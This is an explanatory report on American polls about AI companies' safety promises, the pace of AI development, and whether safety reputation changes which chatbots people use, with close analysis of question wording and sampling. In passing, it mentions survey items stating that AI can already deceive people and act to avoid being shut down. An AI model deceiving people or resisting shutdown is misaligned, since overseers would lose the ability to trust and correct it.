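# Public views of AI companies' safety promises and speed of development, and their effect on which AI products people use

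## What companies promise, and how opinion and choice are measured

A handful of companies build the large AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek offer rival products. These companies compete to release more capable models, and most publicly promise to develop them safely. Pollsters have asked people what they think of this competition and these promises, and market-research firms have recorded which products people download and pay for. Comparing the polls with the market data gives some idea of whether a reputation for safety wins customers. If it does, companies have a commercial reason to be cautious; otherwise the reason has to come from somewhere else, such as law.

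A safety commitment is an AI company's public promise about how it will test, limit, delay or withhold its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company comprehensively rewrote that February, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, with stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to withhold any model that crosses a set threshold of ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattack or AI self-improvement until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

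Both companies' best-known safety commitments concern very large harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic covers lesser harms in other documents, such as its usage policy. Someone who tells a pollster that they care about "AI safety" may be thinking of wrong medical advice, or of what a chatbot tells their child. So a company can fully keep its best-known safety commitment and still seem unsafe to its customers.

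### Why competition makes the promises costly

Testing takes staff, safeguards take computing power, and a delay gives customers time to try a rival. After a security breach in the summer of 2026, OpenAI began to rewrite its safety framework and monitor its models more closely, and the monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Avoiding a catastrophe benefits everybody, including people who use a competitor's product or none. A customer who pays extra for the more careful company gets only a small share of that benefit, which is one reason to expect customers to undervalue this sort of safety even when they care about it.

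Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and has built its policy around it. The company argues that if one developer pauses to put safeguards in place while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry but will not commit to alone.

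Some of its promises depend explicitly on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a model able to automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
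- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safety measures for its own models of that ability, and will delay until it can.
- If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too. This is a reasonable way for a company with rivals to write a policy, but it is hard to summarize in a headline and even harder in a poll question.

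OpenAI is more positive about competition but also worries that it can disadvantage cautious companies. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman credit commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes another sentence from the post, in which they call shared standards essential so that cautious companies don't lose out to competitors. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they also said that the company's September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came at a "real competitive cost", and that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. A company has an interest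 in emphasizing what it loses through its own restraint, since that makes it look responsible and strengthens the case for rules that bind its competitors. The loss is plausible, but nobody outside the company can easily check its size.

On the same day, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier (leading-edge) model to improve later ones. In the same announcement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The difference is a fair indication of how far a company will go alone. Anthropic also delayed the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It took both steps in the month it first sold shares to the public.

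Amodei (2026) nonetheless thinks that competition can help safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, attracts people because of it, and so pushes other companies to copy it. His main evidence is recruitment. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some practice it was known for, and that once a few of them had told the companies they turned down, those companies became much more interested in the practice. He says that something similar "sometimes" happens with customers. This is a much weaker claim than the one about recruits, and Amodei, whose company sells AI products, gives no figures for it. Job candidates in AI also study their employers closely, and it is an open question whether people choosing a chatbot do the same. Surveys and sales data can help to answer it.

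Public opinion of these promises depends partly on the perceived pace of development, meaning how fast companies seem to be releasing more capable models. It may also depend on race framing, which means describing AI development as a contest that one company or country must win. Amodei uses this framing for countries when he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. In its November post, OpenAI rejects it for companies and favours a market in which many can succeed. The same six-week delay can sound prudent or reckless depending on the framing.

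### The steps from a promise to a changed choice

A safety commitment changes which product someone uses only if that person hears of it, believes it, sees a difference between companies, has a usable alternative, and switches.

A hypothetical example shows how a safety promise can reach many people but lead few to change products. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, and 400 of them hear that a rival company has made a stronger safety promise. Half of those 400 believe it, half of the 200 believers conclude that the two companies really differ, half of the remaining 100 could manage with the rival's product, and one in five of those 50 switches. That makes 10 people, or 1% of users, although 40% heard about the promise. If nobody had believed the promise, nobody would have switched because of it, however widely it was publicized.

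Anthropic's safety policy is 21 pages of thresholds and procedures, and very few customers will read it. Most people who know anything about it probably learned it from a news story or an advertisement, or from a friend who had seen one.

AI companies' safety promises are hard to believe because outsiders can check so little. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", and publishes its risk reports with some passages removed. In October 2026 it agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. To rely on that assessment, a customer has to know what METR is and trust it.

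Differences between companies get harder to see as the companies learn from one another. OpenAI noted in 2025 that two of the internal reports in its framework paralleled Anthropic's, and on 30 November 2026 the two companies published proposals for slowing or limiting advanced AI within hours of each other. This complicates Amodei's argument, because if the Race to the Top succeeds, rivals copy the good practice and customers lose their reason to prefer the company that started it. Any commercial reward would have to come before rivals copy the practice.

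A usable alternative is a product that does the job, at a price the person will pay and in a language they speak. Many office workers can't switch, whatever their opinions, because their employers choose their AI tools. Someone who distrusts every AI company equally can't switch to one they trust more, but they can use AI less.

Finally, a person has to overcome habit to act, and may do so only partly, for example by installing a second chatbot while still using the first. Broken promises and accidents work through the same steps, but they give people who hear of them a reason to leave a product rather than start using one.

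People also change products for reasons unrelated to safety. A quarrel between companies can make a little-known app famous, and some people will download it out of curiosity or because they like its politics. A company may release a better model in the same week as a safety story. A jump in downloads after the story could therefore result from the company's safety promise or just from good publicity.

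### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers distinguish stated preferences (what people say they want or would do) from observed behaviour (what they did, as measured by downloads, uninstalls, payments or use). Neither is a truer measure of what people want. A person can sincerely want slower development and keep using the fastest-moving company's product, because their own subscription has no visible effect on the pace.

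Polls record stated preferences, and they are the best way to find out whether people have heard of a promise and believe it. Their most familiar flaw is sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the population it represents. For a simple random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is about 3 percentage points, and the margin for the change between two such polls is over 4. If only 50 of the 1,000 use Claude, the margin for Claude users alone is about 14 points, so most differences between users of rival products are too small to distinguish from sampling error.

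A bigger sample reduces that error but not the others. Wording matters a great deal in trade-off questions, which make people choose between safety and something else, such as speed or a national lead. For example, the invented questions "Should companies slow down to make AI safe?" and "Should American companies slow down if China would then overtake them?" are about the same policy but would probably get different answers. An advocacy group or AI company with its own interests usually has a say in the questions when it pays for a poll, and may publish only the results it likes, so the full questionnaire is more useful than the press release. Many polls use online panels of adults who signed up to take surveys. These panels miss teenagers and may under-represent people who are rarely online or don't speak the survey's language. Weighting the results by age or education only partly corrects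 this.

A brand tracker is a survey that puts the same questions about named brands to fresh samples at regular intervals. Because the wording stays fixed, a slanted question tends to slant every reading in much the same way, so changes over time can still be informative. Trackers often report net trust, the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it, in percentage points. A score of +10 can mean that 35% trust the company and 25% distrust it, or that 12% trust it, 2% distrust it and the rest have no view. Net trust also varies more by chance than a single share does. In the first case, with 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is nearly 5 points. Trackers may also report consideration, the share who say they would consider buying from or using a brand. Consideration is closer to a purchase than trust is, but it is still self-reported. Since each sample is new, a tracker cannot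 show whether any particular person changed their mind.

In a choice experiment, also called conjoint, people choose between products whose features the researcher varies at random, which shows how much they value each feature. The analyst typically gives each product a score, V = a·S − b·P, where S is 1 if the product has passed an outside safety test and 0 otherwise, and P is the monthly price. The more one product's score exceeds the other's, the more likely people are to pick it. The analyst estimates a and b from the choices, and a/b is the extra monthly price that exactly offsets the appeal of the test. With invented values of 0.6 for a and 0.12 for b, a/b is $5, so the sample would split evenly between a tested chatbot at $20 a month and an untested one at $15.

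The main strength of a choice experiment is random variation, which separates the effect of safety from those of price and quality in a way that real markets rarely do. But the researcher completes four of the five steps for participants by telling them about the safety feature, presenting it as true, showing them the difference and supplying the alternative. Unless the experiment involves real purchases, participants also spend no real money. A choice experiment can show that people would value safety if they knew about it and believed in it, so its estimate probably overstates the effect of a promise in the market.

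App and payment data, by contrast, record what people did but show little about why. Analytics firms often estimate downloads from partial data, and their estimates for the same app can differ. People may download an app without using it regularly, and phone figures leave out people who use a web browser. Payment data from a panel of cardholders miss free users and subscriptions that employers pay for. Companies have complete records but choose which numbers to release and when. Retention, the share of a starting group of customers still active after a set time, is one of the most useful measures because it separates people who switched to a product from those who only tried it.

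### Percentages, points and small bases

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that trust in a company rises from 20% to 25% of the public. That is a rise of 5 percentage points, or 25%, because 5 is a quarter of 20. Headline writers tend to prefer the second figure, and a reader who mistakes it for percentage points will think that trust has reached 45%.

Daily app figures bring a related trap. In this invented case, a news story about safety hurts a large app and helps a small one:

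| Invented figures | Ordinary day | Day after the story | Change | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small app: downloads | 10,000 | 30,000 | +200% | 20,000 more |
| Large app: uninstalls | 5,000 | 20,000 | +300% | 15,000 more |
| Large app: regular users | 50,000,000 | 49,985,000 | −0.03% | 15,000 fewer |

The last row counts only the extra uninstalls. Uninstalls quadrupled, but the large app still has 99.97% of its users. If a quarter of the additional people are still active a month later, the small app gained 5,000 customers rather than 20,000.

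The effect of a rise in uninstalls can depend heavily on how long it lasts. If uninstalls stayed at 20,000 a day for three months, the large app would lose about 1.35 million more users than usual, or 2.7% of its total, which most companies would notice.

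## Polls that ask people to choose between safety and speed

Between May 2025 and June 2026, several pollsters asked Americans to weigh caution in AI development against speed. Majorities preferred caution nearly every time, usually by about three to one or more. Support for any particular measure was much less consistent. In one survey, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI in one question and 21% chose it in another, because the pollster had changed the alternative. The polls are therefore good evidence that people prefer caution, but weaker evidence of how much caution they want.

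### Slower with care, or faster with mistakes

The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) briefly reports on the Axios Harris Poll 100, which the news site Axios runs with the pollster Harris. Harris surveyed 2,123 adults in May 2025, according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). Offered two options, 77% wanted businesses to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly and accept some mistakes.

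The two shares add up to 100%, so the published result doesn't show how many people were undecided or content with the current pace. The cautious option also combined slowing down with getting it right the first time. Nearly everyone would like a product to work the first time, and people who thought companies could manage this at full speed had no suitable answer. "Getting it right" could also just as well mean making a chatbot with fewer errors as making a safer one. The 77% figure is therefore probably higher than the share who wanted companies to slow down for safety's sake.

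In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that works on American competitiveness in technology, offered a similar choice but asked about the government. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower development. Another 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure.

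The word "maintain" in Gallup's question made the cautious option sound like keeping things as they were, although the United States had few federal rules written specifically for AI in 2025. Gallup also didn't ask which rules people had in mind. Data security is a familiar worry, so some of the 80% may have cared more about their personal information than about dangerous models. The other option combined maximum speed with weaker rules, so anyone who wanted somewhat faster development under the existing rules had to choose between the cautious answer and "unsure".

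In the same Gallup survey, 79% of respondents said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way. Since 80% chose the rules in Gallup's trade-off question, at least 59% must have both chosen the rules and considered a US lead important (80 + 79 − 100). These views are compatible if people expect to keep both the rules and the lead, and the trade-off question mentioned slower development but not a rival overtaking the US. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026) describes a February poll in which voters still preferred rules when the question mentioned a possible loss of America's lead.

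Gallup, Harris and the other pollsters discussed here all sampled Americans, who live in the country with most of the leading AI companies, so their results don't show how people elsewhere would answer. People in other countries, who mostly use AI made abroad, might accept delay more easily because their own industries would lose less from it, or less easily because they worry more about being left behind.

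### Rating the pace

Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens on 9–11 May 2026, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" Of those surveyed, 71% said AI was advancing too fast, 27% said the pace was right and 2% said it was too slow. This is not a trade-off question, because nobody had to give anything up to answer "too fast", and the question didn't mention safety, companies or the law.

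Three weeks later the same pollster asked 1,604 people whether AI was advancing "too quickly or too slowly", this time offering "don't know" as an answer (Economist/YouGov, 2026). Of these, 65% said too quickly, 22% about the right pace and 1% too slowly, while 12% didn't know. The share who said too quickly was 6 points lower than in May, probably more because of the added answer than any change of mind. Among people who gave an opinion, 74% (65 out of 88) said too quickly, slightly more than in May.

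Polls can also differ by chance. YouGov put the margin of error for its May poll at 3.5 points, and two polls with that margin can easily differ by almost 5 points. The simple formula for a random sample of that size gives a margin of only 2.5 points, but careful pollsters allow for the extra variation that comes from weighting a sample to match the population.

It's also unclear what people thought AI was moving too fast for, though jobs and money are likely candidates. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 51% were very or somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs they and their families depended on, and 64% thought it unlikely to bring economic gains for everyone. In YouGov's later survey, only 22% agreed that everyone on earth would die if anybody built a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), and 50% disagreed. A respondent who fears for their job could know about and believe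 OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises on catastrophic risks and still think that AI is advancing too fast.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a slight majority of Americans thought in March 2026 that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Someone can be surprised by the pace and still be happy with it, so this result doesn't measure the same thing as YouGov's 71%.

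### A pause, a ban or a set of rules

The polling firm Bryson Gillette ran a longer online survey of 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, commissioned it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters of adults support slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds support an immediate pause until safety is proven.

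Respondents rated each policy separately, on a scale from strong support to strong opposition, so they could approve of several at once, and many did. Since nearly three-quarters backed heavy regulation and just under two-thirds backed a pause, more than a third of the sample must have backed both. Those views are compatible, because a country could pause first and regulate afterwards. Other combinations are harder to reconcile. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few of them must have supported both. Separate ratings are a good way to find out which policies people would accept, but they don't show which one people would choose over the others.

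The survey also gave people much of the information they based their answers on. Before asking about benefits and risks, Bryson Gillette described "Expert-level AI", systems that work independently and match skilled humans across many tasks, and "Superhuman AI", systems that far exceed the best humans in almost all thinking tasks. It told respondents that many researchers expect the step from the first to the second to take perhaps months or weeks. Each description included one sentence on supporters' views and one on critics', but respondents then rated dangers that included human extinction and AI systems "becoming impossible to control". If the policy questions came next, as they do in the report, people had just been thinking about the worst outcomes when they answered them.

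Respondents also chose how such systems should be developed. For Superhuman AI, 64% chose one of the two most cautious answers, either that nobody should ever build it (30% of the whole sample) or that development should wait until people confirm it is controllable and safe. For Expert-level AI, 56% chose one of those two answers. In the survey's tables, 17% supported developing Expert-level AI at normal or maximum speed, but its summary gives the figure as just under one in ten, which may be a slip for one in five.

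These results suggest strong demand for a halt. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which researches and polls opinion on advanced AI, tested that demand against other options in June 2026, and much of it turned out to depend on what else people could have. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the full wording and these results:

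| More cautious option | Alternative | Chose the cautious option | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails | No regulation of AI systems | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation of AI systems | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Required government review before release | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
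| Government-led safety standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The ban would have made it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until further research had proved them safe, which is close to the pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Support was also similar, with 63% choosing the ban when the alternative was no regulation. When the alternative was guardrails, support for the ban fell by 42 points to 21%, and 66% preferred guardrails. One sample consisted of adults and the other of likely voters, but many people who approve of a pause would probably be satisfied with less. However, these figures count only first choices, and some of those who preferred guardrails would presumably accept a ban.

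AIPI found a smaller version of the same effect with data centres. Given a choice between barring new ones from their community and allowing them with no rules specific to AI, 57% wanted to bar them. When the second option included guardrails and help for displaced workers, support for the ban fell to 38%, although its wording was identical. A poll that offers only a drastic step and inaction makes the drastic step look more popular than it is.

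*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) claims that its central questions presented regulation with the counterargument attached. This is true of several questions, but not of the main comparison, which produced the 78% to 8% result. That question described guardrails as preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, and mentioned no downsides. It described having no regulation as leaving users with all responsibility for illegal activity, and did not mention innovation or lower prices. The result shows that voters reject a complete absence of rules when they hear mainly about its drawbacks, which is a fairly easy test for regulation to pass.

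Other questions in the survey were better balanced. When AIPI warned of red tape and slower innovation, then asked people to choose between light-touch oversight and a formal safety review, 68% chose the review and 20% chose light-touch oversight. When it mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors, 69% wanted the government to focus on safety review and 19% on helping companies develop AI quickly. These are probably the fairest trade-off results in the survey, and they are about 10 points below the 78%.

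Support for a single proposal also varied, from 59% for government testing of AI models for national-security risks to 65% for a formal review before release and 71% for a bill to make companies test their most powerful systems. AIPI gave arguments on both sides each time, so the mention of a cost can't account for the gap. Part of the reason may be that government experts would do the testing in the 59% question and companies would do it in the 71% question. Gallup's respondents were similarly hesitant about government testers, with 48% wanting the government to run safety tests and 72% wanting independent experts to. Question order may also have contributed, because AIPI asked about the bill after voters had considered statements about losing control of AI.

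Agreement was highest for statements that named no cost. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Respondents tend to agree with statements whatever the content, especially when no downside is mentioned, so figures in the 80s from this format are not comparable with figures in the 60s and 70s from questions that force a choice. In spring 2026, YouGov found that 48% of 1,099 adults wanted AI to be much more regulated and 27% wanted it somewhat more regulated. That question also named no cost, but it let people say how much more regulation they wanted, and more than a third of the 75% in favour chose the milder answer.

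### Companies or governments

Few of these questions were about what AI companies do. Two exceptions were the Axios Harris poll, which asked how companies should develop AI, and one of AIPI's agree-or-disagree statements, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. In AIPI's poll, 82% agreed with that statement. It resembles OpenAI's promise to withhold certain models until it has adequate safeguards. People who agreed with it like the principle, but they may not know that any company has promised something similar.

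Most of the other polls were about what governments should do. Gallup asked what the government should prioritize, and most of AIPI's questions were about federal policy. The Future of Life Institute's list covered rules for the whole industry. YouGov asked about the pace of AI in general, without naming anyone responsible for it.

Support for AI regulation doesn't measure trust in any particular company. Most people want restaurant kitchens inspected, including people who trust their local restaurant. Someone who thinks highly of Anthropic could want a law because it would bind less careful rivals, and OpenAI's leaders have argued for shared standards on similar grounds. A person may also distrust every AI company and still oppose regulation because they distrust the government more.

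Some answers better reflect people's views of the industry as a whole. In AIPI's survey, voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Under the company-led option, firms would judge for themselves whether they met their own standards. In Gallup's survey, only 16% thought each company should write its own rules, but 53% wanted companies to develop a shared set, about the same as the 54% who wanted the government to make rules. People seem to object more to each company writing its own rules, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, than to companies writing rules together.

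In separate questions, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of respondents who thought businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI rose from 73% in April 2025 to 76% in March 2026, and the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. The first question covered any business that uses AI, not only the few companies that develop it. Dissatisfaction with both business and government does not easily lead people to prefer one chatbot over another.

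### How much the majorities can bear

The most serious objection to these polls is that respondents give up nothing by choosing caution. A delayed breakthrough is abstract, and no question asked people to accept a weaker chatbot or a higher subscription price. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

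This doesn't prove that they were insincere. Voters could name only two issues, and prices and wages affect them every week. In the Economist/YouGov survey from the same days, 32% named inflation as their most important issue, more than twice the share for any other. People may also rank AI low, however much it frightens them, because they think they can do nothing about it. But the gap makes it hard to predict behaviour from the polls, because a concern outside a voter's top two is unlikely to decide which AI app they use.

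A second objection is that many respondents know little about AI. Bryson Gillette asked people 16 questions about what AI can already do, and classed 24% as having high knowledge, 61% moderate and 15% low. Ignorance does not seem to explain the caution, because 71% of high scorers were in the cautious group on Expert-level AI, compared with 45% of low scorers. Low scorers were also the only group who most wanted technology companies to decide how the technology develops.

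The test may explain part of this, because some of its correct answers were worrying, such as that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who has read about those dangers scores better and is more cautious for the same reason. People who consider themselves experts are more open to speed. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of people who use AI daily. In Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), 68% of adults called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier. It isn't obvious whether people who feel expert or people who know about specific dangers are the better guide to informed opinion.

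The Future of Life Institute, one of the sponsors, wants tighter limits on AI. AIPI presents its report as independent, but the title has an obvious moral. AIPI also recruited its voters from opt-in web panels. It reports that YouGov repeated some of its questions with the same wording in 2023 and got similar results, which is reassuring about the panels but reveals little about how AIPI wrote the 2026 questions. Bryson Gillette's margin of error of 2.2 points is what the formula for a simple random sample gives for 2,000 people, so it apparently leaves out the effect of weighting.

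Still, pollsters with no such cause found similar majorities. Gallup's 80% came from a survey with a partner devoted to American competitiveness, which would have had little reason to want that result. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reports a mid-May 2026 poll in which voters put protecting public interests ahead of promoting innovation by 80% to 19%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens that February and March and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. AIPI's best-balanced questions produced majorities of 68% and 69% for safety review, smaller than Gallup's or Fox's. A sponsor's influence probably can't explain the general lean towards caution, though it may explain why polls sometimes leave out the options that would have reduced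 that lean.

Agreement among pollsters is less helpful against the first objection. If every question leaves out what respondents would personally give up, every result will be too high by some unknown amount, and more polls with the same omission won't correct the error.

Party made little difference. In Gallup's poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents chose the cautious option, and on YouGov's May question support for caution ranged from 68% among Republicans to 77% among Democrats. Age mattered more. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 91% of baby boomers favoured slower development, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. On Fox's question, 88% of voters aged 65 and over chose protecting the public, compared with 66% of those under 30. In AIPI's survey, 50% of voters under 35 preferred required government review to voluntary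 review, compared with 65% of all voters.

The opinions of people who use their products matter most to AI companies, and these people are less cautious than the general public. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 40% of those who wanted Expert-level AI to proceed at normal or maximum speed used AI tools every day. Among those who wanted a halt or proof of safety first, 30% had never used AI tools. A company that slowed down would please many people who weren't already its customers. Even so, the approach daily users supported most was to regulate AI the way governments regulate other software.

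## Whether people believe the companies' promises

People can want AI companies to be careful without believing that they will be. The largest survey on the subject comes from an AI company, Anthropic, which in June 2026 published the first results of *Public Record*, its survey series on Americans' views of AI (Anthropic, 2026). Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. The share was 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

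### A survey that an AI company paid for

YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It drew 52 samples, one each for the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico, and aimed for about 1,000 people in most of them. Small states therefore had far more respondents per head than large ones, and YouGov weighted the answers to correct for this. Anthropic gives a national margin of error of 0.6 points, so chance has little effect on the national figures, but the margin reaches 9 points in Wyoming.

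Any serious doubts are therefore about the questions. Anthropic counted people who answered "don't know" or skipped a question in the total, so the 15% figure doesn't mean that 85% distrust AI companies. The question was also about who should make decisions. Someone could expect OpenAI to keep a particular promise without wanting it to decide how everybody develops and uses AI. Belief in the companies' promises may well be higher than 15%.

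In another question, people chose from a list the top three things that should happen to ensure that AI serves humanity's interests. Holding AI companies legally liable for harm came first, with 47%, and prioritizing safety over growth second, with 44%. Independent watchdogs with real power got 29%, and slowing AI development for safety got 27%. Since each person had only three choices, the 27% doesn't contradict the majorities who say that AI is moving too fast.

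Legal liability doesn't require anyone to trust a company, because a court can make it pay for harm whether or not it meant its promises. But unless a law requires companies to prioritize safety over growth, they make that choice themselves, and few respondents trusted them with such choices.

Anthropic paid for the survey and chose which results to publish. Its announcement ends by connecting the findings to its own policy proposals, which include mandatory independent testing of the most advanced models and government power to block or recall dangerous ones. Findings that the public trusts independent experts and wants accountability help Anthropic argue for those proposals. It has less to gain from reporting that people trust the federal government more than they trust AI companies, so Anthropic probably did not invent that finding. It does have more to gain from the finding than its rivals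 do, because it presents itself as the careful company.

Polls that no AI company paid for also find distrust. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

### What people think the companies are after

Verasight, a polling firm, surveyed 1,690 adults on 18–19 June 2026 about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). Overall, 43% thought the proposals were primarily designed to benefit the companies, compared with 53% of people under 30. Another 9% of all respondents thought the proposals were primarily designed to protect the public, 15% thought the motives were equally mixed, and 33% weren't sure.

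The question didn't describe the proposals. It also described how a company might benefit, by favouring established firms and blocking competition, which may have made some people suspicious who weren't already. But few respondents chose the mixed answer, which seems the most natural one for anybody who thinks that companies usually have several motives.

Earlier in the same survey, 89% supported requiring companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems, and 89% supported independent review before release. About 80% would let the federal government block a system that posed a risk. These measures closely resemble Anthropic's proposals. The figures are probably too high because Verasight didn't offer a "don't know" answer or mention any cost. Still, many people evidently support the rules while distrusting the companies that ask for them.

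People can consistently support a rule that an AI company proposes while doubting the company's motives. A large company can afford outside testing more easily than a start-up can, so it might propose a good rule requiring such testing for a selfish reason. The motive hardly matters once the rule is law. It matters more for a voluntary safety commitment because the company decides whether to keep it, so people who doubt the company's motives have good reason to doubt the commitment.

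Verasight also asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% weren't sure. Respondents may have seen the government as the less bad of two options. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 67% of adults had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively.

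People regard AI companies as less harmful than social media companies. In Verasight's survey, 37% thought AI companies did more harm than good, 27% thought the reverse, and 37% saw about equal amounts of both. For social media companies, 51% saw more harm than good. A typical respondent seems to think AI companies are useful businesses that shouldn't supervise themselves.

### Whether slowing down would earn trust

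Just Capital, which ranks large American companies on responsible business practices, asked 1,000 adults on 18 August 2026 about pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that 55% of adults, and 72% of people who use AI every day, said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. Among all adults, 72% supported the slowdown, as did 78% of daily users.

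This looks commercially promising for a cautious company, since the heaviest users were the most receptive, but it conflicts with other surveys. In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI daily both at work and in their personal lives were much less likely than the public to want development slowed or stopped. Daily users in Bryson Gillette's survey were also relatively open to fast development.

The wording may explain some of the difference. Just Capital's question gave the slowdown an attractive purpose, whereas Anthropic's limited respondents to three choices from a list that also included liability and other measures. Just Capital's sample is also small and not random, so it calculates no margin of error. If 29% of its sample used AI daily, as in Verasight's survey, about 290 people did. With that number, chance is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap on trust, but it could more easily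 explain the 6-point gap on support.

Daily users were also more worried about the consequences of a pause. Among them, 46% said more competition from Chinese models would be a major problem, compared with 33% of all adults. Daily users were also more open to industry supervision, as 29% preferred to have a coalition of AI technology leaders monitor AI safety, compared with 18% overall.

Even if people predicted their own reactions accurately, the result wouldn't show that one company would profit from slowing down alone, because the question was about trust in AI models generally.

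Companies could also make more public commitments for people to believe in. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* describes the organization's earlier survey of 2,012 adults, whose three highest-ranked priorities for AI were preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. When Just Capital reviewed 1,002 of the largest US-based companies in August 2026, only 10% had published a policy that explicitly addressed the first priority, and 498 had published nothing on any of the nine AI issues it checked. Most of these companies use AI rather than build it. Just Capital offers companies a tool for comparing their reporting with public expectations, so it has an interest in finding a gap between them, but anyone can check whether a policy exists.

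### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic has one of the longest records of published safety commitments, so the history of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a fair test of whether scepticism is justified. The first version, from September 2023, made conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures.

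Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund compared the old and new policies for GovAI, a research organization. The main differences, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, are these:

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready in time | Anthropic pauses | No general promise to pause |
| Rivals have weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic starts lower, and goes higher if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
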